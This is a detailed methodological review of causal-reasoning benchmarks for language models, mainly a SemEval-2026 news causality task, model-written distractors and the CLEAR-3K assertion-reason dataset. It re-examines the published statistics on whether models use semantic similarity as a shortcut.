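Karafyllis and colleagues ran 14 models on the 400 development questions and counted 1,389 answers that missed a cause and only 52 that selected too much. The count of 52 evidently excludes answers that put a distractor in place of the cause, so it understates how often the models chose distractors. On a question with one right answer, any mistake other than an invalid reply means choosing a distractor. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash made about 74 mistakes between them on the 210 questions of this kind. Still, each of the three got 85 to 91 per cent of these questions right, so they avoided most distractors.

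The prompt may partly explain why the models missed causes. It told them to avoid multi-step causal chains and to choose several options only if each was sufficient by itself. There were 42 questions that no model got exactly right. The most common pattern among these, in 18 cases, was that models chose one link of a causal chain and omitted the others. Karafyllis and colleagues argue that errors shared across seven model families point to what the models learned in training, not to the prompt. But every model received the same instructions, so the shared errors don't rule out the prompt as a cause.

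Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *uir-cis at SemEval-2026 Task 12*, tried to fix the opposite problem, in which models select too many options, accepting distractors that fit their prior beliefs instead of the documents. Both descriptions could be accurate for different models and prompts. Neither Cao and colleagues nor the winning team breaks the errors down by pool, so their results do not show whether shared names and keywords mislead models more than background factors do.

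High scores in the competition also come from sources other than causal judgment. The system in *d-itlab at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Terao and Tachioka, 2026) scored 0.91. It judged each option separately and combined those judgments with surprisal, which is higher when a language model assigns a lower probability to the option's words. An option can have low surprisal because it describes a cause of the target event or merely because it is on topic.

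The winning system benefited from how the organizers assembled the questions. In 22.9 per cent of questions, two or more options have identical text. Karafyllis and colleagues wrote eight rules that make a model's answers consistent, for instance by giving identical options the same verdict, even across different questions about the same event. These rules raised their best model's test score from 0.904 to 0.952. They are logically sound, but they work by comparing answers, without examining the causes of the event any further.

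Some questions include the option "None of the others are correct causes." According to Karafyllis and colleagues, 14.6 per cent of questions offer it, and their breakdown of the official answers shows that no other option is sufficient in the same share of questions. If both figures are right, the option is correct whenever it appears. A model trained on these questions could learn to always choose it and get about one question in seven right without reading the news.

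### Distractors written by language models

Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, trained two Llama models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions to write distractors. Each model receives a question and its right answer and produces three wrong answers. A program rejects repeats and copies of the right answer and has the model replace them, but it does not check whether a distractor is true.

Byun and Choi propose two tests of quality. The first, ranking alignment, checks whether new distractors put models in the same order as the old ones. They replaced the distractors in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and ran 21 models on both versions, each with and without worked examples. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.94. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 97 per cent of pairs kept their order. This high agreement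 partly reflects how much the models differed in accuracy, from about 25 per cent, which is chance, to about 80 per cent. Almost any sensible distractors would rank the best models above the worst.

The other test uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the four options. If the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p₄, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

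Entropy is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option, 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two, and 2 when it spreads it evenly across all four. Byun and Choi compared the old and new distractors on three large models in four subject areas. Average entropies were very close (for example, 0.878 and 0.907 for Llama-3.3-70B in the humanities), and only one of the 12 differences was statistically significant.

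Both tests check whether distractors are challenging, but not whether they are wrong. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two options, its entropy is 1 whether the second option is a plausible mistake or another right answer. Average accuracy on MMLU was also about five points lower with the new distractors, which may be because they are harder or because some of them are right.

Human ratings suggest that the second possibility matters for questions about causes. Raters scored how clearly incorrect D-GEN's distractors were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 5.00 in math but 3.76 in commonsense reasoning. Most of the poor commonsense distractors (14 of 22) came from questions about cause and effect. One question asks for a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The right answer is that she made up an excuse, but the distractors include "She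 did not turn in her homework" and "She got in trouble", which are at least as plausible.

Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?* that language models rarely write distractors for school math questions by making small changes to the right answer. Take 1/3 ÷ 1/2, where the right answer is 2/3. Changing the sign gives −2/3, a distractor based on surface similarity. Forgetting to invert the second fraction gives 1/6, a mistake a student might make. The team analyzed 240 samples of written reasoning from two models. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked out a full solution before proposing distractors in 92.5 per cent of cases, and GLM-4.7 did so in 97.8 per cent. In roughly three quarters of those cases, the models then introduced an error at a particular step. They relied on surface similarity in only about 3 per cent of samples, mostly in questions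 about rounding or estimating.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote fewer accidentally correct distractors when it worked through the problem first. When it had to list three distractors immediately, an average of 0.39 per question were correct, compared with 0.02 when it reasoned first.

This may not carry over to explanations. If the answer to a math problem is 2/3, then 1/6 is wrong, but the fact that ice made the road slippery does not settle whether the failure to spread salt did too. The gap between D-GEN's ratings in math and in commonsense reasoning fits this difference.

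### Adversarial filtering

An older approach, adversarial filtering, is to train a simple model to answer the questions and discard those it can solve (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*). The method dates from SWAG, a 2018 benchmark about what happens next in a described scene. Its successor, HellaSwag, appeared in 2019.

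Filtering ensures only that the remaining questions are hard for the filter. A model with different weaknesses may answer them easily, and a stronger one may use clues that the filter missed. Filtering can also favor broken questions. If a distractor is also correct, the filter has a good chance of choosing it and being marked wrong, which keeps the question in the test.

The simile test has a related problem, since He and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to help choose the distractors and then tested it on them. It still scored higher than the three other models they tested, so any handicap was too small to keep it from ranking first, but its score is not strictly comparable with the other models' scores.

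### Partly right distractors, telltale style and the odd one out

Tests of everyday reasoning often include distractors that are partly right. Balepur and colleagues cite research in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20 per cent of the time. In one such question, Ash retakes a failed test and makes up for the failure. The options for how Ash will feel are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The official answer is "accomplished", but all three could be right.

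Errors like this are a particular problem for research on similarity because they occur mainly among the distractors most closely related to the right answer. A model that correctly accepts a partly right reason will look as if it accepted it only because it was on topic. Having people recheck highly similar pairs is worthwhile before blaming a model's mistakes on a shortcut.

Differences in style can also help models identify distractors. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues report that when models see the options but not the question, they can do better on HellaSwag than on any other known benchmark. They recommend that right and wrong options come from the same source. The version of MMLU with D-GEN's distractors also combines human-written right answers with model-written wrong ones, although the distractors copy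 details such as the capitalization and punctuation of the right answers. Models scored lower on this version than on the original, so style did not make the test easier overall, but it may still have provided some clues.

The news task avoids the mismatch because its right and wrong options come from the same timelines. Exam-derived pairs, such as those in CLEAR-3K, can avoid it too. It is less clear whether length gives away the right answer in the news task. Karafyllis and colleagues think it doesn't, because options average 12.6 to 12.8 words in each of the four positions. But right answers are spread almost evenly over the positions, so these averages would be nearly equal even if right answers were much longer than wrong ones. Testing for a length clue requires comparing the lengths of right and wrong options directly.

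Finally, distractors can resemble each other so much that the right answer stands out. One question in the news task asks why Ontario put a 25 per cent tax on electricity exports to the United States. The right answer is that Trump had put 25 per cent tariffs on imports from Canada. The three distractors are that an anarchist shot President McKinley in 1901, that McKinley died that September, and that the states ratified the 16th Amendment in 1913. A test-taker can find the right answer by picking the only event from this century. Presumably the distractors were included because reports on the tariffs discussed the history of American taxes.

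The simile test uses opposites of the right answer as candidate wrong answers and favors those with a high cosine similarity, so the right answer can stand out. For a boy "as ___ as a dog that lost its bone", the options are happy, friendly, sad and glad, and only "sad" is unpleasant. In six of the seven sample items that He and colleagues print, the right answer appears alongside its opposite: innocent and guilty, busy and idle, hot and cold, white and black, slow and quick, sad and happy. A test-taker who finds the two opposites and picks one at random gets half of these items right without reading the sentence, twice the rate for guessing among all four options.

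## The CLEAR-3K test of assertions and reasons

Some exam questions in Indian schools give students an assertion and a reason and ask, among other things, whether the reason explains the assertion. CLEAR-3K is a collection of 3,008 of these questions for grades 9 to 12. Liu and colleagues posted their paper about it in June 2025, and a revised version appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

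Students choose among four answers. The examples below come from CLEAR-3K, lightly reworded, and the last column gives the number of questions with each answer:

| Answer | Assertion | Reason | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Both true, and the reason explains the assertion | If two angles form a linear pair and one is 70°, the other is 110°. | The two angles of a linear pair always add up to 180°. | 1,177 |
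| (b) Both true, but the reason does not explain the assertion | The cerebellum controls the coordination of body movement and posture. | The medulla oblongata controls the center for coughing, sneezing and vomiting. | 718 |
| (c) Assertion true, reason false | The total energy of a freely falling body is the same at every point. | Its kinetic energy is lowest when it reaches the ground. | 616 |
| (d) Assertion false, reason true | Copper is a non-transition element. | Copper has completely filled d-orbitals in its ground state. | 497 |

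Both statements are about what a part of the brain controls, the cerebellum in one and the medulla in the other. But the medulla's role in coughing does not explain why the cerebellum coordinates movement, so this is a related non-explanatory pair.

The copper question is tricky in a different way. Its assertion, that copper is a non-transition element, is false, but copper's full d-orbitals would explain it rather well if it were true. Chemists class copper as a transition element because the d-orbitals are not full in one of its common ions. A student who doesn't know that the assertion is false will probably choose (a).

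The format is still in use. *LearnOpt* (2026), an analysis of about 1,500 questions from India's medical school entrance exam, found that the exam has shifted since 2023 toward questions about spotting a wrong statement, a group that includes assertion-reason questions.

### Where the pairs come from

The questions come from textbooks and exams of India's Central Board of Secondary Education and from materials of its national curriculum council.

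Liu and colleagues used the related non-explanatory pairs as they found them, without matching them to the explanatory pairs on similarity. An exam writer who wants a reason that explains an assertion will often repeat the assertion's key terms. In the original wording of the geometry question, both statements contain "linear", "pair" and "angles". A writer who wants a true statement that doesn't explain the assertion can use another fact from the same chapter, and the two statements about the brain share only "controls", "the" and "and". Across the whole collection, explanatory pairs are slightly more similar on average. Matching would require finding a non-explanatory pair in the same subject, with about the same similarity, for each explanatory pair.

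### The check on the labels

For the 2026 version, two teachers with over three years' experience in science and mathematics subjects checked a random sample of 300 questions. They agreed with the original labels 96 per cent of the time, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

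Two people who picked the four answers at random, in the proportions found in CLEAR-3K, would agree about 28 per cent of the time. So kappa is (0.96 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or 0.94.

This figure covers all four answers, including cases where one statement is plainly false. Most of the roughly 12 disagreements were about whether a related reason really explained the assertion. A random sample of 300 should include about 189 pairs in which both statements are true. If all 12 disagreements were among those pairs, the teachers disagreed with the key on about 6 per cent of them, and kappa for judging whether the reason explains the assertion was about 0.87. This is still high, so wrong labels probably account for only a small part of the models' errors.

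Agreement was much higher than in the news task, where alpha was 0.51, but the figures are not directly comparable. The news annotators labeled pairs from scratch, and alpha measured their agreement with each other. Liu and colleagues compared their two teachers with an existing answer key, and they don't report whether the teachers could see the key or how often the teachers agreed with each other.

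### "Explains" and "causally explains"

The four-answer format requires a student to know whether each statement is true as well as whether one explains the other. Liu and colleagues therefore recast every question as a yes-or-no question about explanation. The right answer is yes for the 1,177 explanatory pairs and no for everything else. They report results separately for pairs in which both statements are true, since a model can reject the other pairs just by spotting a false statement. Qwen3-32B, one of the best models, has an MCC of 0.66 on all the questions but 0.55 when both statements are true.

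The exam question is whether the reason is "the correct explanation" of the assertion, while the recast question is only whether the reason explains it. If a reason gives only part of the explanation, the right answer might be no under the exam's wording and yes under the new wording, but the labels come from the exam.

The prompt also differs between the two versions of the paper. In the 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues, the models must judge whether the reason "explains" the assertion, and in the 2026 version whether it "causally explains" it. Yet the main results for all 21 models are identical to the second decimal place. The models' word choice is partly random, so a new run with a different prompt would be unlikely to reproduce every number. Presumably all the results come from one of the two prompts, but it is unclear which.

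The difference matters most for the 763 mathematics questions, a quarter of the collection, because explanations like the geometry one aren't causal. A model that applied "causally" strictly would reject most of the explanatory pairs in mathematics and score lower. The models evidently didn't do this, because their MCC is higher in mathematics than in six of the seven other subjects. Either their prompt didn't include "causally" or the word didn't affect their answers.

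The teachers also seem to have ignored the word "causal". Their instructions asked about a "genuine causal explanation", and their sample should have contained about 30 explanatory pairs from mathematics. If they had read the instructions strictly, they would have disagreed with the answer key far more than 12 times. Running both prompts on the mathematics questions would show how much "causal" changes the models' answers.

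### Results when both statements are true

Liu and colleagues tested 21 open models, meaning models that anyone can download, from five families. The models have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the figure before the B in each name gives the size in billions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Explanatory accuracy | Rejection accuracy, both statements true | MCC, both statements true | Rejection accuracy, one statement false |
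| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 0.12 | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Phi-4-4B | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
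| Gemma3-4B | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Five models share the best MCC, 0.55. One of them, Qwen3-32B, accepts about 1,000 of the 1,177 explanatory pairs and about 220 of the 718 merely related ones, so nearly one in five of its yes answers is wrong. Its accuracy is 79 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for answering yes every time.

Liu and colleagues conclude that small models reject too many pairs and large ones accept too many. They suggest that as models grow, they become more sensitive to relatedness without getting better at telling explanations from related statements. The smallest and largest LLaMA models seem to fit this. The 1B model accepts 12 per cent of explanatory pairs and 13 per cent of related ones, so it rejects most pairs and cannot distinguish the two kinds. The 70B model accepts 85 per cent of explanatory pairs and 36 per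 cent of related ones.

The 70B model is much better than the 3B model at telling explanatory pairs from merely related ones. Its acceptance rate is 32 points higher for explanatory pairs but only 4 points higher for related pairs. If the larger model were only more sensitive to relatedness, it should have accepted many more of both.

The trend also depends on the model family. It appears in LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5, the two families Liu and colleagues plot. In the Phi-4 family, the larger model is better at rejecting related pairs and no more likely to accept explanatory ones. Among the Qwen3 models, rejection accuracy rises from 0.65 at 1.7B to 0.76 at 14B, then falls to 0.69 at 32B. Gemma3 is already very permissive at 4B.

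The published figures for Phi-4-14B are inconsistent, which is another reason for caution about these shifts between yes and no. The main results give it an explanatory accuracy and a rejection accuracy of 0.78 each. But the counts that Liu and colleagues print with their similarity scores show it accepting 1,048 of the 1,177 explanatory pairs (0.89) and rejecting 480 of the 718 related ones (0.67). The two accuracies add up to 1.56 either way, but MCC is 0.55 for the first set of figures and 0.58 for the second, so it again favors a more permissive model.

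Chance variation between runs should change accuracy on 1,177 pairs by a point or two, not 11, so the model probably answered under different conditions. The figures for the smaller Phi-4 model also disagree, but those for the two Qwen3 models with published counts match. If conditions can make one model answer yes this much more often, a similar shift between a small model and a large one is weak evidence that size caused it.

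### Pairs that contain a falsehood

Most of the larger models reject pairs that contain a falsehood, and Qwen3-14B does so 94 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models have learned that explanations must be true.

A model can reject most pairs containing a falsehood without noticing the errors. LLaMA3.2-1B rejects 93 per cent of these pairs, but it also rejects 87 per cent of related pairs and 88 per cent of genuine explanations. A better test is to compare the rejection rate for pairs with a falsehood with the rate for related pairs in which both statements are true. For Qwen3-14B, the first rate is 18 percentage points higher, so it seems to notice many of the errors. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gap is one point.

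Most of the models reject pairs at about the same rate whether the assertion or the reason is false. Qwen3-32B rejects just over 90 per cent in both cases. Gemma3-12B is an exception, rejecting 78 per cent of pairs with a false reason but only 68 per cent of those with a false assertion. Models may wrongly accept some pairs because the prompt does not rule out the looser sense of "explain". For example, a model could accept the copper pair without classifying copper as a non-transition element.

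### Results in the original format

Liu and colleagues also gave four Qwen3 models the original question with its four answers. Qwen3-32B got 73.2 per cent right, while choosing (a) every time would get 39.1 per cent. Its answers were:

| Right answer | Model chose (a) | Model chose (b) | Model chose (c) | Model chose (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Reason explains assertion | 961 | 112 | 64 | 40 |
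| (b) Reason does not explain assertion | 195 | 436 | 53 | 34 |
| (c) Reason false | 69 | 46 | 481 | 20 |
| (d) Assertion false | 115 | 26 | 32 | 324 |

The model's most common mistake was to accept a related reason as an explanation, which it did in 195 of 718 cases (27 per cent). It made the opposite mistake on only 10 per cent of explanatory pairs. In the yes-or-no version, it accepted a similar share of related pairs, 31 per cent, so the stricter wording of the exam question doesn't seem to help much.

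The four answers also show when the model is wrong about whether a statement is true. Of the 216 explanatory pairs that the model got wrong, it misjudged 104 because it took a true statement to be false. In the yes-or-no version, this mistake looks like a failure to recognize an explanation. It can also lead to a correct answer. The model chose (c) or (d) for 87 related pairs, and for those pairs a no would have been right for the wrong reason. So the yes-or-no version does not fully separate recognizing explanations from knowing the facts.

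The counts give a rough estimate of how much this matters. Treating (a) as yes and every other answer as no gives an MCC of 0.54 on pairs where both statements are true, close to the 0.55 from the yes-or-no version. Leaving out pairs where the model judged a true statement false raises it to 0.61. Most of the shortfall remains, even though the pairs whose facts the model knows may also be easier in other ways.

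Larger models did only slightly better in this format. Accuracy rose from 70.2 per cent at 4B to 73.2 per cent at 32B. The models mistook 214 related reasons for explanations at 4B, 176 at 8B, 188 at 14B and 195 at 32B.

These counts don't show why the models accepted those reasons. Similar wording could have misled them, but a model could make the same mistakes because it lacks the biology or physics needed to tell that a reason doesn't explain the assertion, or because it applies a looser standard for what counts as an explanation.

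### Differences between subjects and grades

Liu and colleagues break down the results by subject for the largest model in each of four families. The MCCs again cover only pairs in which both statements are true:

| Subject | Questions of all four types | Average MCC | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 605 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.44 |
| Physics | 576 | 0.37 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Geography | 145 | 0.41 | 0.30–0.52 |
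| Chemistry | 597 | 0.42 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Political science | 122 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| History | 100 | 0.47 | 0.23–0.57 |
| Mathematics | 763 | 0.53 | 0.45–0.61 |
| Economics | 100 | 0.58 | 0.51–0.65 |

The CLEAR-3K paper suggests that biology is hard because living systems have many interacting causes, while mathematics and economics follow more explicit rules. Physics does not fit this explanation, because school physics is at least as rule-bound as economics yet has the second-lowest score.

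The scores could also reflect how the questions were written. MCC depends on the mix of explanatory and related pairs, and Liu and colleagues don't give the mix for each subject. Related pairs may also be harder to reject in some subjects than in others. For example, a biology chapter contains many true statements about the same organ, and some of them partly explain each other. The economics score is based on 100 questions, and only about 60 of them would have two true statements if economics followed the overall pattern.

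Models also do worse on questions for older students. The average MCC is 0.49 in grades 9 and 10 and 0.36 in grades 11 and 12, which Liu and colleagues attribute to harder content and subtler causal relationships. Part of the drop comes from the mix of subjects. Biology and physics make up a quarter of the questions in the lower two grades and half of those in the upper two, which have no questions from history, geography, political science or economics. Weighting each subject's average score by its number of questions gives about 0.45 for the lower grades and 0.41 for the upper ones. As a rough estimate, the mix accounts for about a quarter of the drop.

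### GPT-5 models and later tests

The 2026 version adds two small commercial models from OpenAI, which Liu and colleagues tested on 400 questions, 100 for each answer:

| Model | Explanatory accuracy | Rejection accuracy, both statements true | MCC, both statements true | Rejection accuracy, one statement false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

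GPT-5-mini, the larger of the two models, accepts more explanatory pairs and more merely related pairs. The accuracies on the two kinds of pair add up to 1.54 for both models, so GPT-5-mini just has a lower threshold for accepting a pair. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger commercial models also put matching meanings ahead of checking causes, but GPT-5-mini could have a looser standard for explanations without relying any more on similarity. Unlike the full collection, the sample has equal numbers of explanatory and related pairs, but this hardly affects the comparison with the open models. With the full collection's mix, GPT-5-mini's accuracies would give an MCC of 0.56.

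There appear to be no published results on CLEAR-3K for models released in 2026. The full-size GPT-5 is also missing, so the ceiling of 0.55 applies only to open models of up to 72 billion parameters and two small commercial ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in the limitations section of the 2026 version and say that their results are not a fundamental limit for future models. Elsewhere, they still suggest that the problem may lie in the architecture of language models.

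Other collections of assertion-reason questions don't fill the gap. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on exam questions in 11 Indian languages, including 811 assertion-reason questions. Gemini 2.5 got 55 per cent of these right and GPT-5 got 41.4 per cent. But in the sample questions printed in the paper, the four options are that both statements are true, both are false, only the assertion is true, or only the reason is true. None of them is about whether the reason explains the assertion, although the instructions in one question are to consider the statements as cause and effect. The scores also depend heavily on how well a model reads languages such as Bodo and Dogri.

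The closest results in *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) are for assertion-reason questions about Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.67 per cent and GPT-4o scored 62.96 per cent. These scores match 18 and 17 right answers out of 27, so the models may differ by a single question. Both models are older than GPT-5.

Neither version of the CLEAR-3K paper reports how well people do on the test. The teachers' agreement with the key suggests that experts would do much better than an MCC of 0.55, but the teachers were checking questions with guidelines and examples for each answer, not taking an exam. An average student might do no better than Qwen3-32B. Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues collected human ratings for *ExpliCa*, a test of causal and temporal relations between events, but people rated how acceptable the sentences sounded. Some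 human data for CLEAR-3K may already exist, since students have answered many of its questions in real exams.

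## Reading a confusion matrix split by similarity

The main evidence that models use similarity as a shortcut on CLEAR-3K is a confusion matrix in which each cell also gives the average similarity of its pairs. Making such a matrix takes three steps:

1. Give every pair of assertion and reason a similarity score.
2. Sort the pairs into four cells by their true label and the model's answer.
3. Compare the average similarity of accepted and rejected pairs, separately for explanatory pairs and for related non-explanatory pairs.

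If a model favors reasons that resemble the assertion, the related pairs it wrongly accepts should be more similar than the ones it rejects, and the explanatory pairs it wrongly rejects should be less similar than the ones it accepts.

The comparison between accepted and rejected pairs has to stay within one true label because explanatory pairs may be more similar on average than merely related ones. If so, even a model that made no errors would accept pairs with a higher average similarity than those it rejected.

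### The figures for Phi-4-14B

Liu and colleagues scored the pairs by cosine similarity, using an embedding model called Linq-Embed-Mistral. These are the results for Phi-4-14B when both statements are true, as averages and standard deviations:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanatory pairs | 0.590 ± 0.073 (1,048 pairs) | 0.553 ± 0.080 (129 pairs) |
| Related non-explanatory pairs | 0.571 ± 0.072 (238 pairs) | 0.547 ± 0.083 (480 pairs) |

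In both rows, the accepted pairs are more similar on average than the rejected ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on similarity as a proxy for causality.

They support this with t-tests and a regression. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The published values are 6.05 for the explanatory pairs, 4.71 in absolute value for the related pairs, and 11.04 for all accepted pairs compared with all rejected ones.

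The regression predicts the odds that the model makes an error. For related pairs, the coefficient for similarity is 4.41, so a 0.1 rise in similarity multiplies the odds of wrongly accepting a pair by e^0.441, or about 1.55. The interaction between similarity and true label is −12.60, so the coefficient for explanatory pairs is 4.41 − 12.60 = −8.19, and the same rise multiplies their odds of an error by about 0.44. The regression has a pseudo-R² of 0.097, which Liu and colleagues take to mean that similarity explains about 10 per cent of the variance in the model's errors.

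### Tests on synthetic data

Liu and colleagues ran the t-tests and the regression on a synthetic dataset, generated to match the counts and similarity scores in the matrix, rather than on the real pairs. The tests therefore add no evidence beyond the matrix itself. Synthetic pairs have no wording or subject matter, so the tests cannot show whether the pattern holds within a single subject, such as biology, or depends on a few odd questions.

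The calculations below use the published averages, standard deviations and counts. The results are not in the CLEAR-3K paper and need to be checked against the individual pairs.

The t values follow directly from the matrix, without any synthetic data:

| Comparison | Difference in similarity | Published t | t from the matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanatory pairs, accepted and missed | 0.037 | 6.05 | 5.4 |
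| Related pairs, accepted and rejected | 0.024 | 4.71 | 3.8 |
| All pairs, accepted and rejected | 0.038 | 11.04 | 10.2 |

The published values are all somewhat too high, probably because of the particular random numbers in the synthetic dataset. The lower values are still well beyond chance, so the differences in similarity seem real.

Much of the interaction of −12.60 arises because the regression predicts errors rather than yes answers. An error is a yes for a related pair and a no for an explanatory pair. Even if similarity raised the odds of a yes equally for both, the coefficients would be 4.41 for related pairs and −4.41 for explanatory pairs, giving an interaction of −8.82.

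The pseudo-R² is also misleading. It measures how much better the regression fits than a model that assumes one error rate for all pairs. But Phi-4-14B's error rate is 11 per cent on explanatory pairs and 33 per cent on related ones, and this difference alone gives a pseudo-R² of about 0.073. Similarity adds only about 0.024. (This assumes McFadden's version of the measure, the default in much statistical software.)

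The paper's two sets of results for Phi-4-14B also disagree on pairs that contain a falsehood. In the matrix, the model rejects 956 of 1,113 such pairs, or 86 per cent, which matches the paper's text, but the results table gives 92 per cent. The similarity scores therefore seem to describe a run in which the model accepted more pairs. The counts for the two Qwen3 models match the main results when both statements are true, so those parts of their matrices are safer to rely on. When one statement is false, their rejection rates are also lower in the matrices than in the results table (90 per cent against 94 for Qwen3-14B, and 89 against 91 for Qwen3-8B).

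### How large the differences are

The gap among related pairs is 0.024, or about 0.30 standard deviations, given a standard deviation of about 0.08 within each cell. If the scores are normally distributed, a random wrongly accepted pair is more similar than a random rightly rejected pair about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if similarity made no difference. Among explanatory pairs, a random accepted pair is more similar than a random rejected one about 63 per cent of the time.

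Liu and colleagues published the same matrix for three other models. The next table gives the gap between accepted and rejected pairs for all four, in standard deviations:

| Model | Explanatory pairs | Related pairs | Pairs with a false statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-4B | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

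All the gaps are in the same direction, but they don't support the suggestion that larger models are more sensitive to relatedness. For related pairs, the gap is smaller in the larger Phi-4 model and about the same in the two Qwen3 models. Four models are too few to establish the opposite trend, and the difference between the Phi-4 models could be due to chance.

When one statement is false, the gap almost disappears in the two larger models. Liu and colleagues think that models rely less on similarity in these cases, perhaps because they check the facts. This fits the larger models but not the smaller ones, which still have clear gaps. If Phi-4-14B tended to accept similar pairs in general, there should be some sign of it in the 157 pairs with a falsehood that it accepted.

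### A perfect model and a similarity-only rule

Liu and colleagues write that an unbiased model should have similar scores in all four cells. That would be true only if explanatory and related pairs were equally similar. In fact, combining the cells in each row gives an average of 0.586 for explanatory pairs and 0.555 for related ones. (All four models' matrices give these same two averages, which suggests that the similarity scores themselves are consistent.)

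A perfect model would therefore accept pairs with an average similarity of 0.586 and reject pairs averaging 0.555. The t-test comparing all accepted pairs with all rejected ones would then give a t of about 8.5. Phi-4-14B's t of 10.2 is not much higher, so most of that result reflects how the exam writers wrote the questions.

At the other extreme is a similarity-only baseline, a rule that accepts every pair above some cosine and rejects the rest. To say yes as often as Phi-4-14B does, the rule needs a cutoff of about 0.54. If similarity is normally distributed among explanatory pairs and among related ones, the rule accepts 74 per cent of the explanatory pairs and 58 per cent of the related ones. The table compares the three, with average similarity in each cell:

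| | Explanatory, accepted | Explanatory, missed | Related, accepted | Related, rejected | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect model | 0.586 | none | none | 0.555 | 1 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.590 | 0.553 | 0.571 | 0.547 | 0.58 |
| Similarity-only rule | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The rule is right 62 per cent of the time, no better than answering yes to everything, while Phi-4-14B is right 81 per cent of the time. The rule's gap among related pairs is about 0.13, more than five times Phi-4-14B's. For Qwen3-14B, whose counts for these pairs match the main results, a rule with the same share of yes answers also gets an MCC of about 0.16, compared with 0.55 for the model. Similarity may bias these models' judgments, but they cannot be relying mainly on it to tell explanations from related statements.

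These results apply to similarity measured as the cosine between Linq-Embed-Mistral embeddings. A language model might respond to a kind of similarity that this measure captures only partly. If so, the published gaps understate how much similarity matters.

Similarity predicted the right answer much better on an older test, COPA, in which a model must choose which of two alternatives is the cause, or the effect, of a given event. Han and Wang (2021), in *Doing Good or Doing Right?*, report that a model that only measured similarity got 66.8 per cent right, close to the 69.5 per cent for BERT, a 2018 language model trained for the task. Similarity could account for nearly all of BERT's score, but the two models may have got different questions right. Han and Wang therefore also altered the questions, which gives stronger evidence than comparing total scores.

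### Other explanations of the pattern

A model could produce the pattern in the matrix without using similarity at all. One possibility is that the more similar related pairs are closer to being real explanations. Take the assertion "Iron rusts faster in seaside towns" and two true statements offered as reasons:

- Iron rusts when it meets water and oxygen.
- Iron is denser than aluminum.

Neither statement explains why iron rusts faster by the sea, which happens because of the salt. But the statement about water and oxygen explains part of the rusting process, and it is also more similar to the assertion. A model that judged explanations by their content, and sometimes got them wrong, would probably accept that statement more often than the one about density, as would a class of students.

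Some of the labels may also be wrong, especially for very similar pairs. When two teachers checked a sample of the labels, most of their disagreements with the key were about whether a related reason explained the assertion. Suppose 6 per cent of the related pairs, or 43 of 718, are actually explanatory, and Phi-4-14B accepts 38 of them. If those 38 have an average similarity of 0.59, like other accepted explanatory pairs, removing them shrinks the gap only from 0.024 to about 0.020. If their average is 0.65, the gap shrinks to about 0.010. A few wrong labels could therefore change the gap considerably, but only if they are concentrated among very similar pairs.

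The pattern could also come from differences between subjects. Here is an invented example with 100 related non-explanatory pairs in each of two subjects:

| | Chemistry | History | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs the model accepts | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Pairs the model rejects | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Average similarity of accepted pairs | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.577 |
| Average similarity of rejected pairs | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.551 |

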